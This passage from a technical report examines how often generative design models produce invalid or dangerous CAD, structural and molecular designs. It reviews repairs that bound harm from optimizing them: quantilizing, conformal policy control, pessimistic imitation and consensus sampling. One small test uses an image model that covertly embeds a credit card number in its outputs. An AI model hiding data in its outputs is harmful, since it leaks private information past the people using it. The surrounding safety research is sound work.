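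Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs at least about as well as its best mentor, and that its own optimizing never triggers a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has done so. The second guarantee covers the weakness the 2024 theorem exposed, but only if the mentors are safe. It also relies on a history of rewards, which a search for a single heater doesn't have.

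## Errors measured in generative design models, and five repairs

The corrected limits depend on how much probability a model gives to designs that engineers would never make. Benchmarks of generative design models measure that probability only indirectly, through how often a model's output fails a check, such as whether a CAD program produces a solid part.

### How often generated designs fail

The simplest check on a generated CAD program is whether it runs and produces valid geometry. *Text2CAD-Bench* (2026) counts an output as invalid if the code crashes, runs for more than 60 seconds, or produces empty or degenerate geometry. Specialized models now do well on such checks. In *CAD-WAM* (2026), 99.5 percent of the new model's programs ran, while an older model produced no solid for 586 of roughly 8,000 test parts.

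Failures are more common when the checks cover engineering requirements. *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) gave eight general-purpose AI models, most of them from 2025, one attempt at each of 300 parts. It first tested whether the program ran and produced a valid solid that survived export to a standard file. It then checked the part against the dimensions and features in the brief and against three manufacturing rules: walls at least 1 mm thick, holes at least 2 mm wide, and holes no deeper than eight times their width.

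Newer models do better, at least on small tests. In *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave 12 written briefs to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its designs met every listed requirement in all 12 cases and were valid solids in 11. When it worked from engineering drawings, all the parts were valid in 6 of 8 cases. The best system on the 100 tasks in *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 and scored 61 percent. This is an average score for matching the required shape and dimensions, not the percentage of parts that were correct.

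Generative models can also decide where to put material in a structure with given supports and loads. *Optimize Any Topology* (2025) found that its model's layouts often failed because they had no material exactly at a load or support. A few steps of ordinary optimization repaired many of these layouts, but the limit on harm doesn't cover designs that a program modifies after drawing them. *OAT3D* (2026) describes a three-dimensional model of the same kind. It counts a layout as a failure if the simulation can't solve it, if it deforms more than twice as much as a reference design, or if it uses too much material.

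PoseBusters is a common set of checks that tests whether a molecule's three-dimensional shape is physically plausible. It looks for errors such as impossible bond lengths and atoms that are too close together. *Temporal Selective Exploration for Reinforcement Learning-Guided Continuous-Discrete Flow Matching* (2026) applies these checks to the ordinary output of a molecule generator. *PMO-Dock* (2026) applies them to the 1,335 generated molecules that scored highest in simulated docking, which predicts how a molecule fits into a protein. It also applies them to 308 known ligands (molecules that bind to proteins) after docking them with the same program.

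| Designs | Check | Share failing |
|---|---|---|
| CAD programs tested by Singh and colleagues | Produces a valid solid | 57% |
| The valid solids among them | Brief and manufacturing rules | 58% |
| Layouts in *Optimize Any Topology* | Structural failure | 39%, or 16% after 5 to 10 optimization steps |
| Ordinary generated molecules | PoseBusters | 8% |
| Top-scoring molecules in *PMO-Dock* | Docking, then PoseBusters | 44% |
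| Known ligands in *PMO-Dock* | Docking, then PoseBusters | 23% |

### Why a valid design can still be dangerous

A failed check doesn't show that a design is unprecedented or harmful. Known ligands fail docking tests 23 percent of the time, and about 5 percent of the human-designed bicycles in *FRAMED* broke geometric rules. A CAD program that crashes produces nothing to build, so it can't injure anyone.

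The more serious problem is a dangerous design that passes the checks. Heater F could be dangerous even if it is a valid solid with thick walls and exactly the requested dimensions. GPT-6 Astra met all the listed requirements, but Zou and colleagues found gaps in its designs where parts should join, and mechanisms whose parts lacked the connections to transmit motion. Most models in *MUSE* (2026) tend to make fewer holes than the reference designs have, and a missing hole in a heater could be a missing vent.

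A design that passes at one size may still be unsafe at another. Singh and colleagues describe a flanged part whose program wrongly linked the flange radius to other dimensions. The program produced a solid at every radius they tried, but at the smallest radius the stress was 3.43 megapascals, compared with 1.15 in the reference part.

Simulations and building codes are closer to tests of safety. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) added simulated loads to its checks. Only one of the leading AI agents it tested produced any design that passed every check, and only after retrying with feedback from the simulation. In *Vibe Building* (2026), a generated building must first stand in equilibrium and then satisfy national rules for gravity, wind and earthquakes. Such checks can prevent many harms, but only those that the people who wrote the rules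 foresaw.

Discarding invalid output can also make dangerous designs more common among those that remain. In *CADEngBench*, 432 of the 2,400 programs, or 18 percent, passed both checks. Suppose 0.1 percent of the 2,400 had been dangerous but had passed. They would make up 0.56 percent of the filtered output, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could draw them more than half the time.

It is unclear how often selection makes faults more common in practice. The top-scoring molecules in *PMO-Dock* failed almost twice as often as known ligands, as expected if high scores favoured errors. But without a failure rate for ordinary output from the same generators, the effect of selection can't be separated from the generators' usual errors. In *Temporal Selective Exploration*, steering a generator towards better-scoring molecules reduced the share that failed from 7.9 percent to 5.6 percent for one protein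 and to 7.3 percent for another.

None of these tests is large enough to justify strong selection. At q = 0.01, the earlier example required unprecedented heaters to have a total probability below 1 in 100,000. Showing this would take about 300,000 samples with no unprecedented heater among them, and somebody would have to judge every sample.

### Drawing from the stored designs

The simplest repair is to quantilize the record directly instead of a model of it. The original limit on harm then holds with no correction for model error.

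The limit also applies relative to a wider population of human designs if the recorded designs are independent draws from it. Picking at random from the best k of n recorded designs is then the same as the sampling procedure described earlier, which has a multiplier of n/k. *BIKED* has 4,512 bicycles, so picking at random from the best 45 gives a multiplier of about 100 relative to either the record or the wider population.

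Choosing only from stored designs cannot produce a new one. This may be acceptable for someone choosing a standard bracket, but not for someone looking for a new drug. If few stored designs fit a brief, an engineer may be tempted to adapt one, for example by stretching a child's bicycle frame to fit an adult. The adapted frame is not in the record, so the limit on harm no longer covers it. Using an unaltered design for a new purpose is also risky, because a hook that has never failed as a coat hook may fail when it lifts an engine.

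### Measuring the harm of the model's own designs

An engineer who wants new designs can use the generative model itself as the base distribution and measure the average harm of the designs it produces. The limit based on that average holds even if the model imitates people badly, because the average already includes any injuries from heater F.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses such measurements to set how far an optimized system may depart from a safe one. Applied to design, the method starts with a safe rule, such as a generative model, for producing designs. The average harm of these designs is already within a tolerance α. A second rule is optimized for score and may be unsafe. The method combines the two by limiting how much more probable the optimized rule can make any design than the safe rule does.

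Let S(x) be the probability of design x under the safe rule and T(x) its probability under the optimized rule. For a cap β, the combined rule gives each design the smaller of T(x) and β × S(x), then divides by the total, ψ, so that the probabilities add up to 1. A very small β reproduces the safe rule, and a very large one reproduces the optimized rule. Because of the division, the likelihood ratio between the combined and safe rules can be as high as β/ψ, which is larger than β whenever T(x) exceeds β × S(x) for some design.

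Suppose the safe rule imitates the human heater catalogue, and the optimized rule produces E 80 percent of the time, D 15 percent, C 3 percent, and A and B 1 percent each.

| Cap β | Largest likelihood ratio | Expected score | Expected hidden harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 1.76 | 0.00255 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.0064 |
| 1 | 10 | 3.3 | 0.0243 |
| 10 | 33 | 4.07 | 0.0718 |
| None | 80 | 4.72 | 0.1615 |

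At β = 1 the harm multiplier is 10, the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.1, but the quantilizer scores higher (3.6). That fits Taylor's optimality result. The new method's advantage is that it uses data to set the cap. With a tolerance of 0.01, an engineer who knew the injury rates would choose β = 0.1 from this table.

An engineer who doesn't know them calibrates the cap as follows:

1. Draw designs from the safe rule and record the harm each one causes.
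2. For a small β, weight each result by how many times more probable that design is under the combined rule than under the safe rule. The weighted average estimates the combined rule's harm.
3. Add one imaginary result with the worst possible harm, B, and the largest weight that any design could have.
4. If the adjusted average is within the tolerance, raise β and repeat. Stop at the last value before the average exceeds the tolerance.

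The search starts from the safe end because picking the boldest rule that appears safe would favour rules whose harm is underestimated in the data by chance. The imaginary result allows for a harmful design missing from the sample.

That allowance determines how much data the method needs. Suppose harm is either 0 or 1, all n recorded designs are harmless, and the largest likelihood ratio is M. The weights average about 1, so the adjusted average is about M/(n + M). To permit M = 100 with a tolerance of 1 in 1,000, n must be about 100,000. The rule of 3/n required 300,000 harmless designs for the same M and tolerance, because it gives a 95 percent upper limit. Conformal policy control limits only the average harm over repetitions of the whole procedure, including data collection.

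The guarantee is that expected harm is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε.

Here ε measures stability as the average relative change in the chosen cap when one calibration record replaces another. If B = 1, α = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the guarantee is 0.0199, almost twice the tolerance. Certifying a risk of 1 in 1,000 would therefore require a cap that hardly depends on any single record. This may be hard to achieve for rare harms, because one injury in the data could change the cap considerably.

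Prinster and colleagues prove this for exact weights, which take too long to compute when the data come from several rounds of optimization. Their program estimates the weights instead, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it. The method also needs the probability each rule gives to a design, and it assumes the mix of requests stays the same. Its guarantee is an average over requests, so a heater model could be within the tolerance overall but produce dangerous designs for bathrooms.

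The method was tested on an artificial problem that resembles the design of proteins and other biological molecules. The task was to improve sequences of 32 symbols, and the test defined some sequences as infeasible. A small language model proposed sequences, learned from the results and proposed more. Without the method, more than 80 percent of its proposals soon became infeasible. With the method, the infeasible share stayed near the chosen tolerance. At tolerances above 0.6, the final results were also slightly better than without the method, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

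This is encouraging evidence that capping likelihood ratios can still allow improvement. But a tolerance of 0.6 allows most proposals to fail, and no manufacturer could accept that if failure meant injury. The test also defined loss as infeasibility on a synthetic function, which a computer can check immediately. For heaters, someone would have to build each calibration design and wait to see whether it hurt anyone.

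### An imitator that asks for help

The remaining repairs are meant to prevent the model from producing dangerous designs in the first place. The ideal imitator in the theorem on novel situations would give heater F some probability if there were any plausible explanation of the record under which engineers might build it.

Cohen and colleagues instead recommend a pessimistic imitator, which Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda had described in 2022. It ranks models of the demonstrators from most to least probable given the record. It keeps a model if its probability is at least a fixed fraction of the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. The imitator then gives each action, or here each design, the lowest probability that any kept model gives it.

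Suppose the imitator keeps three models of the heater catalogue. One is exact, one moves 1 percent of its probability from A to F, and one moves 1 percent from A to E. The lowest probabilities across the three models are 49 percent for A, 30 for B, 15 for C, 4 for D, 1 for E and 0 for F. These add up to 99 percent, and the imitator requests a design from a human engineer the remaining 1 percent of the time.

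If the true human distribution is among the kept models, no design is more probable under the imitator than it is among human designs. The multiplier K for the imitator's error is then at most 1, and unprecedented designs have zero probability. A quantilizer that uses the imitator as its base therefore keeps the original limit on harm, 1/q times the human base rate. The guarantee also covers AI agents, because any agent within a given KL budget of the imitator is within the same budget of the demonstrators, which is not true of the ideal imitator.

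An engineer should not scale the imitator's probabilities back up to 100 percent. If the kept models disagreed so much that the lowest probabilities added up to only 20 percent, scaling up would multiply every probability, and the limit on harm, by five. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 should instead draw from the best-scoring 10 percentage points of the 20 that remain. If only 6 points remained, it should draw from those 60 percent of the time and ask for help the other 40 percent.

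How often the imitator asks for help depends on how cautious the engineer is about discarding the true model. Cohen and colleagues show that the true model stays among those kept with probability at least 1 − δ if the fixed fraction is below δ times the model's initial weight. With an initial weight of one in a million and δ = 1 percent, the fraction must be below one in 100 million. The imitator then keeps many unlikely models, and each extra model can only lower the probabilities. Requests for help become rarer as people answer them. The sum of the cubes of the request probabilities is finite, but this allows a decline nearly as slow as one over the cube root of the number of steps. At that rate, the imitator would ask about 1 percent of the time after a million steps.

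The method isn't yet practical because no computer can consider every possible model of the demonstrators. Cohen and colleagues had no experimental results and call a workable approximation an open question. One option is to train a handful of models and use the lowest probability among them, but if every trained model gave F a probability of 1 percent, the imitator would too. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this option where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the handful covers all the relevant possibilities.

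### Agreement among several models

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, describe a method that needs only a few trained models and doesn't require any of them to match human behaviour exactly. The user has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which ones. Each round has three steps:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw a design from it.
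2. Find the probability that each of the k models gives to that design.
3. Accept the design with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these values divided by the average of all k.

If no design has been accepted after R rounds, the program abstains.

The program is unlikely to accept a design that one model makes often and the others never make. Suppose there are three heater models, s is 2, and only one model ever produces F. The two smallest probabilities for F are both zero, so the program always rejects it. If two of the models give F a probability of 1 percent and the third gives it zero, the average of the two smallest is 0.5 percent, and a single round has a 0.5 percent chance of outputting F. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could then draw F half the time.

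The theorem guarantees that the chance of a harmful output is at most R times the average chance under the s safest models. This holds for any definition of harm, and the same argument works for harm measured on a scale. Quantilizing the output multiplies the limit by 1/q, so with R = 10 and q = 0.1, expected harm can be up to 100 times the average for the safest models. That average must still be measured, because the theorem doesn't compare the models with human engineers.

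The drawback is that the method abstains if none of its R rounds accepts a design. This happens with probability (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the chance that a single round accepts a design. Z depends on the models' overlap, meaning how much probability they give to the same designs. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 20 percent, the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9^R, or 35 percent after ten rounds. More rounds reduce abstention but weaken the limit on harm.

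The overlap between two models may be small for complicated designs. Suppose each model writes a design in 100 steps, and at each step 5 percent of its probability goes to options that the other never uses. If they otherwise agree, their overlap for the whole design is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap for tightly specified outputs, such as chemical formulas. The method may therefore suit small molecules better than detailed CAD models.

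Training all the models on the same record would increase their overlap, but it could also give them the same faults. If the record never shows which wall thicknesses are safe, three models trained on it may all produce thin walls. Using separate records would make shared mistakes less likely but would also lead to more abstention.

In a small test, one of three image sources hid a credit card number in every image it produced. Choosing a source at random would have returned such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none over 30 prompts, and its abstention rate fell from 37 percent with one round to zero with four. With so few prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could still be as high as 12 percent. The test also made unsafe images easy to detect, because the other sources would almost never have produced them. A later paper, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*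 (2025), describes the control over risk as partial and proposes a variant meant to identify the unsafe models.

### Training on labelled failures

Engineers can also train the model on labelled failures as well as good designs, to teach it where safe designs end.

*Constraining Generative Models for Engineering Design with Negative Data* applies this idea to generative adversarial networks, where a generator learns to produce designs that a second program, the discriminator, can't distinguish from real ones. An earlier method trained the discriminator to put failed and generated designs in one group and good designs in another. The new method uses three groups, so the discriminator also learns how good designs differ from failed ones. It also rewards the generator for variety, because a model that avoids failures tends to produce only a narrow range of safe designs.

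The largest gains came on simple two-dimensional test problems. In one, 11.9 percent of the output was invalid after training on 16,000 valid points, compared with 2 percent after training on 1,000 valid and 1,000 invalid points. Results on 12 engineering tasks were more mixed, as these five show.

| Task | Invalid output, ordinary training | Earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gearbox | 0.33% | 0.02% | 0.07% |
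| Welded beam | 1.7% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Car in a collision | 4.8% | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| Bicycle frame | 4.8% | 2.9% | 5.5% |
| Ship hull | 94% | 94% | 92% |

The earlier method usually produced fewer invalid designs than the new one, but its designs were less varied. Neither method improved the ship hull results much. Of the five tasks, the car task is the closest to a test of harm, because its constraints concern safety in a collision.

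Training on failures has no guarantee like the quantilizer's limit on harm, and selecting high-scoring designs can undo much of the benefit. If 0.07 percent of gearboxes are still invalid and those score best, they make up 7 percent of the draw at q = 0.01. Likewise, if 0.5 percent of welded beams are invalid, the invalid ones could make up 50 percent of the draw. The engineer would still need to measure the harm of the retrained model's output before choosing q.

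The labels can come from people or from automatic checks, which take less effort. For *Censored Sampling for Topology Design* (2025), people marked structural layouts that had detached or weakly attached pieces. A program trained on these labels then steered a generative model away from such layouts. Human labels were useful because weak attachments are hard to detect automatically.

Both kinds of label cover only known faults, so neither would have kept asbestos out of heaters before people understood its dangers.
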